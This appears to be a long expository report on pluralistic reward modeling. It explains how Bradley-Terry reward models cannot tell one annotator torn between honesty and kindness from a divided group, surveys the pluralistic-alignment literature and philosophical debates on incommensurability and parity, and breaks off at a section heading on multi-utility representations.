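# Conflicting values within one person and differing preferences between people in pluralistic reward modeling

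## The two meanings of pluralism and how reward models learn from choices

In research on aligning artificial intelligence with human values, "pluralism" has two meanings. Philosophers mostly use "value pluralism" for the view that there are several basic values, such as honesty and kindness, which do not reduce to one. A single person can hold several of these values and find that they conflict. Engineers mostly use "pluralism" to mean that people differ, for example in whether they want frank or gentle answers, and that a system should not serve only the majority. Both meanings matter for reward models, which score each possible chatbot response, usually with a single number. Developers train a reward model on human choices between responses, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

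Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a treatment is likely to work, and it isn't. One response says so bluntly. Another comforts the patient and leaves out the worst news. A company shows both to a hundred annotators, the people whose ratings or choices serve as training data. Every annotator is certain of their choice. Fifty pick the blunt response because they put honesty first, and fifty pick the comforting one because they put kindness first.

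Now suppose the company hires a single annotator and gives her a hundred cases of this kind. She cares about both honesty and kindness, and she cannot say which response is better. She doesn't think they are equally good either, because a slight improvement to one would not make her prefer it (philosophers call this the small-improvement test). The form has two buttons, so she presses one each time. She presses each button fifty times, and the company's record is again 50 to 50. Once the names are removed, the company cannot tell from the record whether the choices came from one torn annotator or a divided group. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this holds for anonymous two-way choices in general.

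### Values, preferences and completeness

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang et al., 2023) defines values as the intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that a preference is mathematically just an ordering of two options, which researchers interpret variously as a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgment. The ordering does not include the reasons behind it. Each member of the divided group has a preference and a value that explains it, while the torn annotator holds both values and has no preference on this question.

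Standard theories of rational choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Representing preferences with a single number per option makes the same assumption, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for what completeness rules out, a pair of options where a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

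Such gaps might exist because some values are incommensurable, meaning that people cannot measure them on a common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this claim from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number that a rational agent would maximize.) This conclusion needs a stronger premise than value pluralism, namely that for some choices people have no settled rate of exchange between their values. A person who holds honesty and kindness as separate values but has a settled rate of exchange between them could still have complete preferences.

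### From choices to scores

Reward-model training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers have the model produce two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the best one. They then take a copy of a language model and replace its final layer with a component that outputs one number, the score r. Training adjusts this copy until its scores fit the recorded choices.

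To say what "fit" means, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the blunt response scores 1.2 and the comforting response 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose the blunt response about 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that we can recover only differences in reward from pairwise choices.

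Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice pushes the score of the chosen response up relative to the other response, and the push is larger the less probable the choice was under the current scores. If those scores give the blunt response a 69% chance of being chosen, each choice of it pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.31, and each choice of the comforting response pushes them together with a strength of 0.69. If the recorded choices are split 69 to 31, these pushes cancel and the scores stay where they are. If they are split 50 to 50, the pushes together are stronger overall, and the gap shrinks until the scores are equal.

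So the two responses get equal scores in both versions of the patient's case. In a theory of one person's preferences, equal scores mean that the responses are equally good. But every member of the divided group thinks one response or the other is better, and the torn annotator denies that they are equally good.

The tie also affects what the chatbot does. In the next stage of training, developers adjust the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, two responses with equal scores keep the relative frequency they had before. If the chatbot gave the comforting response nine times as often as the blunt one, it will continue to do so, and its old bias will remain even though the recorded choices looked perfectly balanced. Exact ties are rare in practice because a reward model generalizes from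 many comparisons at once, and an incidental feature such as response length may determine which score is higher.

At least one early system let people decline to choose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. People could mark one clip as better, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as a label split evenly between the two clips, which has the same effect on training as two people choosing opposite clips. The torn annotator could have said that she was unable to compare, but the researchers left those comparisons out of the database, so the reward model would have learned nothing from her answer.

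Later work on language models collected choices in ways that made conflict even harder to see. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time on which summary was better, and that the project usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. A single label cannot show whether other people would have disagreed or whether this person hesitated. A good part of the disagreement may have come from oversight or misunderstanding rather than values, since the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time.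 A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons and has no place for a pair that the labeler cannot order.

The Bradley-Terry formula above also has no term for the annotator's identity. It assumes, in the words of Liu and colleagues, that all annotators share "the same latent preference mechanism". For the divided group, a modeler can fix this by writing r₁ for the first annotator's scores, r₂ for the second's, and so on. Preference heterogeneity refers to such stable differences between people, which a modeler represents with different reward functions. This fix does little for the torn annotator, because her own reward function would still assign a single number to each response. It can predict that she will press each button half the time, but only by scoring the responses as equal.

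### How pluralistic alignment came to mean differences between people

The phrase "pluralistic alignment" could have taken the philosophical meaning of pluralism, in which values conflict within one person, instead of the engineers' meaning, in which preferences differ between people. *Value Kaleidoscope* starts from the philosophical meaning. In its opening example, a person considers lying to a friend to spare the friend's feelings. Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it. The project used GPT-4 to list 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, and to label whether each one supports or opposes the action. Such conflicts can arise within one person, but Sorensen and colleagues also introduce pluralism through two people who decide differently in the same situation, and they criticize AI systems for erasing differences within groups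 by majority vote.

A year later an overlapping team wrote the paper that gave the field its vocabulary. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap to pluralistic alignment, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The patient would get both the frank view and the reassuring one, or a response that combines them.
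- A steerably pluralistic model reflects a perspective that someone specifies, which can be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. Told to put honesty first, it gives the blunt response.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. For the divided group, it would be blunt with half of all patients and comforting with the other half.

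Distributional pluralism suits surveys and social simulation better than advice. A coin toss can exactly reproduce how often the torn annotator picks each answer, but it doesn't explain to a patient why the choice was hard. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the related argument that pluralism requires value conflict to stay visible within a conversation, which no property of the overall distribution of outputs guarantees.

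Sorensen and colleagues also define three kinds of benchmark, or standard test. One of these, the multi-objective benchmark, scores a model separately on several objectives and reports every score. One model beats another outright only if it does at least as well on all objectives and better on at least one. If one chatbot scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8, neither beats the other outright. To rank them, someone has to combine each chatbot's scores into one number, usually with a weighted sum. This step is called scalarization. The ranking then depends on the weights: equal weights produce a tie at 0.65, while a weight of 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness puts the more honest chatbot ahead by 0.70 to 0.62. The definition doesn't involve a population, and honesty and kindness would still conflict if only one person had ever used either chatbot.

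A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can follow many different weightings on request. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks, "and most of machine learning", are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable and people cannot trade them off.

Their third kind, the jury-pluralistic benchmark, does need people. It models each juror as a function that scores responses, then combines the scores using a welfare function, a rule for weighing one person's good against another's. Suppose half the jurors give the blunt response 1 and the comforting response 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a frank but gentle response 0.4. Maximizing the average score favors either extreme, which averages 0.5. Maximizing the lowest score favors the frank but gentle response, because either extreme gives half the jury 0. Choosing between these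 rules is a question of fairness between people, which does not arise for a single torn annotator. As Sorensen and colleagues note, the jury approach also assumes commensurability, meaning that jurors' scores can be compared on one scale, which may not be true.

Of the six definitions, only the distributional model and the jury benchmark require a population. Later work narrowed the idea. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) defines value pluralism as the existence of multiple irreducible moral values that can conflict, then immediately concludes that language models should capture legitimate diversity and not collapse to an average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), covers 70 works and classifies them partly by whose preferences define success: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Only 29 works qualified for the main classification, which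 required a declared and empirically grounded human reference of this sort, even for work centered on values. The survey treats personalization to an individual as a neighboring topic. Wu and Bodhwani present these as sorting rules, not judgments of importance, but the resulting table has no cell for a conflict within one person.

This drift has a practical reason. A survey or a list of annotator identities shows directly that people differ, and it provides something to test a model against. Ordinary choice data provides no such test for inner conflict. The field's habit of working with preferences adds to the problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. Agreement among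 the readers was about 85% on the use of preferences but only 54% on whether a paper was monist (committed to a single basic value) or pluralist. The low agreement on this second question makes any count of pluralist papers unreliable and suggests that the meaning of "pluralist" is unsettled. Smart and colleagues themselves explain pluralism first as the existence of several goods and then as variation across societies.

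Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, argues that implementing pluralism involves two levels of contested choices. First-order choices concern what counts as a value, whose values to include, how to measure them and how to settle conflicts. Second-order choices concern legitimacy, meaning who has the authority to make the first-order choices and by what process. A developer can survey thousands of people and still have decided alone that pairwise comparison is the right way to measure what they care about, and that decision is enough to remove the torn annotator's conflict from the record. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial appeals to pluralism hide a monist approach. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), a short talk, she said that many projects she had reviewed were not based on any theory of value pluralism.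 She also holds that no single implementation is the correct one, so replacing the engineers' meaning of pluralism with the philosophers' would not settle how to implement it.

Choice records alone cannot show what is lost when developers model a torn person as if she were a divided group, or what a model of a divided group captures that an account of one person's values cannot. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values when a choice is hard, because there is no preference to record. It adds that a button marked "incommensurable" would help only if respondents could reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. The first question is whether a person's values can lack a common measure, which is a matter for philosophical argument. If they cannot, there is little to lose by modeling the person as a group. Proofs can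 then establish which differences a given kind of data could reveal, and tests of actual reward models show what developers recover from the data they have. Only experiments and annotators' records can show how often people are torn and whether the records contain any trace of it.

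## Philosophical arguments that one person's values can lack a common measure

### From conflicting values to incomparable options

Isaiah Berlin argued that no one can fully achieve all fundamental values together. Justice may require a judge to punish a criminal when mercy would mean forgiving him. A man who learns that his wife has been unfaithful gains knowledge but loses happiness. Berlin called values that conflict in this way incommensurable, and he concluded that any political ideology built around one fundamental value would sacrifice others.

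Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) separates the claim that values can lack a common measure from several other claims that philosophers have also called "incommensurability." One of these, incompatibility, is fairly weak. A shopper with ten dollars may be unable to buy both wine and cheese, even though their prices put them on a single scale. Value pluralism goes further and denies that the basic values reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts G. E. Moore with W. D. Ross. Moore thought that many different things are good but all share one simple property, goodness, in varying amounts, so he was not a pluralist at the basic level. Ross thought there are several basic duties with nothing in common.

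Chang uses "incommensurable" only for values that can't be measured together on a cardinal scale, which is a scale with units, like a thermometer's. If fairness and pleasure are incommensurable, nobody can correctly say that the fairness of a tax is worth 20 units more than the pleasure of a dessert. Aristotle may have been the first to hold such a view, since he denied that money could truly measure all goods, though he thought it could measure them well enough for practical purposes.

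Two options are incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Chang adds that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Two careers may be incomparable as ways of living well but easy to compare for financial security.

Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable, because ranking doesn't require a common unit. The ancient Greeks found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, but they could see that the diagonal was longer. Values can work in the same way. Suppose a man could deliver a single letter for a resistance movement, but his mother would die if he left her to do it. Staying with her is clearly better, even if no unit measures both loyalty to a cause and love for a parent. So Berlin could be right about values,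 and every choice could still have a best option or an exact tie. To show that some choices have neither, philosophers need an argument about the options themselves.

### The small-improvement argument

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who could either leave for England to fight with the Free French or stay with his mother, who needed him in order to go on living. Suppose that neither option seems better to the student, even after long thought. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer route to England, should settle the matter. It does not seem to, which suggests that the options were not exactly equal.

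The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, gives the general form of this argument. The version here applies it to the student and adds the unstated steps. Every comparison concerns what he has most reason to do, all things considered.

1. Joining the Free French is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining by the safer route is better than joining by the ordinary route.
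3. Joining by the safer route is not better than staying.
4. If joining by the ordinary route and staying were equally good, anything better than joining by that route would also be better than staying.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Two options can compare in only three ways: one is better, it is worse, or they are equally good.
7. So joining and staying are incomparable (from 1, 5 and 6).

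The argument first appeared as a claim about preferences and only later as a claim about value. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Applied to preferences, the argument is that the student has a preferential gap because he does not prefer either option, prefers the safer route to the ordinary one, and still does not prefer the safer route to staying. This conclusion is much easier to defend than step 7 because it describes only his attitudes. He could have such a gap even if one option were in fact better and he had failed to see it.

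### Four explanations of the student's case

Joseph Raz accepts every step of this argument. His example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Raz thinks people still have reasons for each option when the options are incomparable. In his view, the student has good reasons to join and good reasons to stay, and either choice would be justified.

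Raz also argues for incomparability from the nature of certain relationships. In his example, a husband is indignant when someone offers him a large sum to leave his wife for a month. Raz's explanation is that a person capable of companionship does not treat it as comparable with money. He denies that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability would hold equally in both directions, but this attitude does not. People refuse to sell a friendship but would gladly give up money to gain one if they could, which suggests that they rank friendship above money, at least up to some threshold. If Chang is right, the indignation supports a ranking, and the case for incomparability has to rest on examples like the student's.

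Chang's own explanation of such examples rejects step 6. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) holds that options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that some hard cases involve comparable options and neither ignorance nor vagueness, and concludes by elimination that some relation other than better, worse or equally good must hold between those options.

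The difficult part is showing that the options are comparable at all, and for this Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She then claims that a small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and with each one after that, including Michelangelo.

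Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". It has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which one grain of sand never makes the difference between a heap and no heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang had anticipated this objection and denied that "is comparable with" is vague, but one should distrust the principle that small differences never matter when it is applied repeatedly along a long chain. The chaining argument seems too weak to establish parity on its own.

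Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options as on a par if reason permits preferring either. A student who prefers to join and another who prefers to stay could then both be reasonable. Formal versions of this idea often use permissible weightings, which are the ways of weighing values that a person could reasonably adopt.

Giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single number is simpler, but it does not work. Joshua Gert suggested this approach, counting one option as better only if its lowest number is above the other's highest. If joining and staying both range from 4 to 8, and joining by the safer route ranges from 5 to 9, the rule correctly ranks neither joining nor staying above the other and does not rank the safer route above staying. But the ranges for the two routes also overlap, so the rule cannot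 rank the safer route above the ordinary one, as step 2 requires. Chang rejects the rule because it violates basic axioms of comparison.

John Broome explains hard cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and adding one hair does not change that. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that joining is better than staying, and a slightly safer route would not make it true. If so, steps 1 and 3 are not true, because each is a claim that something is *not* better. They seem true only because people confuse "it is not true that joining is better" with "it is false that joining is better".

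Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for a zone of cases where it is simply false that either option is better. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out the parts of the argument. It compares one musical career with a series of legal careers ranging from terrible to superb. The musical career is better than the worst legal careers and worse than the best. If there is a zone in the middle where it is simply false that either is better, its upper edge should be blurred, because "better" is vague. Near that edge there should be a legal career for which it is false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out. It states that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true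 that *x* is better than *y*. The edge would therefore be sharp, so Broome concludes that the middle zone is itself vague.

The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it. Without the principle, defenders of the vagueness view can still appeal to simplicity. They can argue that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, there is no need for incomparability or a fourth relation.

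The last explanation is ignorance. Donald Regan holds that, of any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. On this view, which philosophers call epistemicism, step 1 or step 3 is false and the student cannot tell which. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from language, arguing that when any comparative word, such as "better", is applied to two things, either one ranks higher or they tie.

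One objection is that the student's difficulty may remain even when he knows all the ordinary facts. Derek Parfit raised this objection in defending his own view that some options are only imprecisely equal. He thought that people who knew everything would know about this imprecision. An epistemicist can answer that the student might know every fact about the war and his mother's health and still be ignorant about value. This answer is hard to refute, but accepting it means believing in an exact ranking that no one may ever be able to discover.

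All four explanations predict the same behavior. A person who is unsure which option is better will also still hesitate after one option is slightly improved, because making a route slightly safer does little to remove a large doubt. The small-improvement test can therefore show that someone does not regard two options as equally good, but not which of the four explanations is correct.

### Regret and unmet claims

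Another argument is based on regret. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker pointed out that a person can choose correctly and still have reason to regret what she gave up. Suppose that staying was the better choice for Sartre's student. His mother lives, but he has done nothing for the Free French, and their claim on him remains unmet. His regret would be puzzling if the options differed only in how much of a single value they offered, since nobody regrets taking two ten-dollar bills instead of one. Pluralists explain the regret by saying that he gave up a different kind of value, which more of what he got would not replace.

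Monists, who believe in a single basic value, can reply that regret does not require different values. A rescuer who can reach only one of two boats saves the ten people on one and grieves for the five on the other. Human life is the value at stake on both boats, and the rescuer has more to regret when more lives are lost. The same reply applies when the options seem evenly matched. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and her anguish does not depend on the children having different kinds of value. A choice between pleasures can also leave something to regret because, as Stocker himself observed, the thrill of good news and a lazy afternoon at the beach are both pleasures, but having one doesn't give you the other. Thomas Hurka has also argued that monists can make sense of rational regret.

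Pluralists could reply that the rescuer's case still involves plurality, because each person on the second boat had a separate claim to be saved. That seems right, and Chang notes that John Rawls's "separateness of persons" rests on the idea that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a hardship to another. But this means that what remains after a choice may be a person's unmet claim rather than an unrealized value.

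Regret also doesn't directly support incomparability, because Williams and Stocker describe regret after a correct choice, and in their clearest cases one option was better. Regret is better evidence that a ranking leaves something out. Even if the student were certain that staying was better, the ranking alone would not show what he owed to the Free French or why he might try to help them later.

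### Objections to incomplete rankings

When two options are incomparable or on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good. This report calls such options "unranked", and a ranking that contains them is incomplete. Critics argue that incomplete rankings lead to bad choices.

One objection is that a person could lose money through a series of choices that each seem justified. Suppose Raz's musician could switch to a legal career. The legal career is unranked with her musical one, so she switches. She then hears of a musical career slightly worse than her first. This too is unranked with the legal career, so she switches again. Finally, someone offers to restore her original career for a small fee. It is better than the one she has, so she pays and ends up where she started, with less money.

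Broome replies that people may change their minds, so the musician is not irrational if she now rejects her earlier decision, though it would be puzzling if she endorsed both decisions at once. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that constant switching defeats the purpose of a career, since careers take commitment to succeed. These replies suggest that a person with unranked options needs a policy for sequences of choices, but they do not imply that she must rank every pair.

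Objections based on uncertainty are harder to answer. Caspar Hare devised one such puzzle in 2010, and *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum, 2024) illustrates it with a fire from which you can save only one of two boxes. One box holds a portrait of your grandmother and the other your son's graduation yearbook, and these are unranked for you. A $100 bill is attached to one box, but you have forgotten which box holds what. It seems obvious that you should take the box with the money, since the chances are otherwise the same. Yet whichever item that box holds, getting it with $100 is not better than getting the other item, so it is unclear why you must take the money.

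Many people would answer that a gamble can be better overall without being better in any particular situation. In 2024, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears published *Share the Sugar*, which presents a dominance argument that avoids this answer. (They call all unranked options "incomparable", so their argument applies equally to parity.) Suppose that a certain life as an artist and a certain life as a banker are unranked, and that $1,000 more in salary would not change this. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people:

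| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists with $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

Lottery 1 gives Ann an even chance of being an artist or a banker. Lottery 2 gives her the same chances, plus $1,000 if she becomes an artist, so it is better for her. By the same reasoning, it is better for Ben. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle they call Personal Good, under which a lottery is better overall if it gives someone better prospects and everyone else prospects at least as good. (The exact principle also requires that each person's chance of existing stay the same.) By this principle, Lottery 2 is better overall.

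An outcome with two slightly richer artists is not better than one with an artist and a banker, because one of the two people changes from banking to art, and those lives are unranked. An outcome with two bankers is not better either, for the same reason. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than, or even as good as, any outcome of Lottery 1. The principle of Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Since Lottery 2 cannot be both better and not better, Tarsney and colleagues conclude that at least one assumption must be rejected, and they offer the argument as a reason to reject the assumption that some lives are unranked.

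Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* shows that some principles similar to Personal Good are faulty when options can be on a par. Those principles count a change as an improvement if it is better for someone and "not worse" for everyone else. They can produce a cycle in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Hedden's criticism does not apply to Personal Good, because it has the stricter requirement that prospects be at least as good for everyone else.

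Personal Good is open to doubt for independent reasons. Some egalitarians care whether people end up equal as well as whether their chances were equal. One might also deny that a lottery can be good for a person at all, because she benefits from the life she gets, not from the chance of it. Tarsney and colleagues also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict when infinitely many outcomes are possible, even if every outcome is ranked, so at least one of the two principles cannot hold in every case.

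Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply for defenders of incomplete rankings is to reject Negative Dominance. The reason is easiest to see if we treat an incomplete ranking as a set of complete ones. Suppose one reasonable scoring gives the artist's life 10, the improved artist's life 11 and the banker's life 6. Lottery 1 always produces a total of 16, while Lottery 2 produces 22 or 12, an average of 17. Another reasonable scoring reverses the two careers and gives the artist's life 6, the improved artist's life 7 and the banker's life 10. Lottery 1 again produces 16, and Lottery 2 produces 14 or 20, which also averages 17. Lottery 2 has the higher average on both scorings, although they differ on which of its outcomes is better than 16. It therefore seems reasonable to prefer Lottery 2, whatever Negative Dominance implies.

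To give this reply, several defenders of incomplete rankings would have to abandon the stronger principle they use to answer Hare's puzzle, because it implies Negative Dominance. Harvey Lederman, one of the three authors, had already reached a related conclusion about preferences. His *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance together conflict with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries survive when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Lederman explores theories that keep incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance but drop Independence. These results make incomplete rankings harder to maintain than their defenders had supposed, but leave open what to give up. One may also find it odd for a principle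 about coin tosses to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's.

### What makes a choice hard

If neither option is better, the student could toss a coin. The theories above differ on why he should agonize instead, and Chang and Tenenbaum disagree about whether any of them explains the difficulty.

In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) argues that what justifies a choice is how the options compare in the respects that matter. On this view, if the student's options were incomparable, nothing could justify either choice, and his careful thinking would rest on a mistake. Raz and Amartya Sen would disagree. Sen holds that a choice is justified as long as no other option is better. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang concludes that hard choices are hard because the options are on a par.

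Knowing that his options are on a par does not settle what the student should do, but Chang thinks commitment can. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts such as his mother's need, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. Given reasons rule out many options, so no one can make contract killing a worthy career by committing to it. When the best remaining options are on a par, given reasons do not decide between them, and the student can commit himself to staying. His commitment creates a new reason to stay. It also gives him a reason not to switch if he faces the same choice again, which is how Chang answers the case of the musician who pays to return to her first career. Anders Herlitz objects that such two-step theories violate a plausible condition on how choices should change when options are removed, and that they can still let a person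 lose money unless Chang adds further rules for the second step.

Tenenbaum thinks Chang hasn't explained why some choices call for careful thought even when the person already knows that neither option is better. He distinguishes choices that require careful thought from those that are painful or take willpower. Choosing to lose an arm to save your life, for example, is painful but takes little thought.

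His example is Mary, a professor who has advised many colleagues about early retirement. She has always found that retiring and staying on are unranked, and she has good reason to think the same is true in her own case. It would still be bizarre for her to pick one without thinking about her own life. If the options are roughly equal, or if it is vague which is better, more thought seems pointless. It also seems pointless if the options are simply on a par, because Mary already knows that both are permitted.

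Tenenbaum argues that commitment does not solve the problem. Suppose Mary deliberates about whether to commit to retirement. If her given reasons favored that commitment, retirement would be the better option and the two options would not be on a par. If she appeals to a reason she has created, we can ask why she created that one. Either way, the kind of thinking she does would have to change once she knew the options were on a par, but she would go on weighing her grandchild, her students and her savings as before.

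Tenenbaum's solution is that a good choice must be made for the reasons that make it good. He calls this the Kantian condition, after Kant's view that only actions done from duty have moral worth. For example, a menu might offer a soup that is tasty and healthy, a soufflé that is tastier but unhealthy, and raw broccoli that is healthier but not tasty. Choosing the soup for both taste and health may be fine, but choosing it for taste alone is a mistake because the soufflé is tastier.

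On this account, Mary knows that some reasons would justify retiring, but she still has to work out whether her own reasons do. Suppose she retires to be near her family in Minnesota and overlooks a new policy that would have let her work from there. Her reason doesn't justify retiring, because she could have had both her family and her salary. Wanting to write a novel might have justified it. The same account applies to Hare's puzzle. You can leave the $100 behind for the sake of the yearbook if you know which box holds it. Otherwise, a chance of getting the yearbook is no reason to leave the money, because the box with the money offers the same chance.

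Tenenbaum allows that people may sometimes choose without deliberating. When the boxes are open and the reasons are clear, a person may simply save the portrait or the yearbook. Picking without thought is wrong when the choice will shape many of a person's aims and she has not checked whether her reasons survive comparison with the alternatives. He admits that he has no conclusive independent argument for the Kantian condition. Still, his explanation of Mary's case is more convincing than Chang's, because it explains why she keeps thinking about the same things. Chang's theory better explains why someone might stand by a choice afterwards, and Tenenbaum accepts a weaker version of that idea, since people shape their aims further as they carry them out.

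### What the arguments establish, and what depends on parity

If steps 1 to 4 of the small-improvement argument are true, some options are unranked, and no single number for each option can represent how they compare. This result does not depend on parity, since incomparability also leads to it. Sen's permission to choose any option that no other beats and Tenenbaum's account of why Mary must think do not depend on parity either. The argument from regret, if sound, shows instead that a person can have a complete ranking and still lose something that the ranking does not record.

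Chang's claim that unranked options can still be compared depends on parity. Because she holds that comparisons justify choices, she also needs parity to show that the student's choice can be justified. Her account of commitment depends on it too, because the will can add a reason of its own only when given reasons leave the options on a par. Her later proposals for AI use this part of the theory. Someone who prefers Raz's explanation could accept that values conflict and that some options are unranked without accepting any of this.

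On the ignorance explanation, the annotator who could not choose between the blunt response and the comforting one doesn't know which is better, but a correct ranking exists, and a model's scores could match it. On the vagueness explanation, there may be many acceptable ways to make "better" precise, each with its own complete ranking. She would then resemble a group of people who disagree, although no member of that group would share her doubt.

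## Formal results on representing one conflicted person and many differing people

### From one score to a set of scores

Giving each option a single score implies a complete preference relation, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. An incomplete preference relation therefore has no utility function that matches it exactly, as *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) notes.

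The founders of utility theory already had doubts about completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who found it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealization. They also quote Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". The usual way to do without it is to replace the single function with a set of functions, U, called a multi-utility representation:

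A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

A person is indifferent between A and B if every function scores them equally, and has a preferential gap if some functions score A higher and others score B higher.

In the patient's case, suppose the blunt response, A, scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and the comforting response, B, scores 2 for honesty and 8 for kindness. A+, a slightly more informative version of A, scores 8.5 for honesty and 2 for kindness. The torn annotator thinks honesty could reasonably get a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, with the rest going to kindness.

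| | Honesty weighted 0.4 | Honesty weighted 0.6 | Averaged weight, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| B (2, 8) | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| A+ (8.5, 2) | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.25 |

A+ scores higher than A under both weights, so it is better. B is unranked with both A and A+, because in each pair neither response scores higher under both weights. The two weights therefore reproduce the small-improvement test. With kindness fixed at 2, a blunt response is unranked with B when its honesty score is between 6 and 11, so it would need a score above 11 to rank above B.

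Averaging the weights to 0.5 reduces that whole range to a single point. A and B now tie at 5, and any improvement to A puts it ahead of B. The averaged score places A+ 0.25 ahead of both A and B, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the annotator will choose A+ about 56% of the time against either one. But she can see at once that A+ is better than A, and she can't say whether it is better than B.

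In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok call a function like the averaged score an Aumann utility. It agrees with every strict preference and every indifference that the person has, and it adds rankings where she has none. Maximizing it always selects an option that she does not consider worse than any other available one. A chatbot that always preferred A+ to B would never act against her preferences. But nobody could recover her preferences from the score, or learn from it that B would also have been acceptable.

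### What a set of functions can and cannot represent

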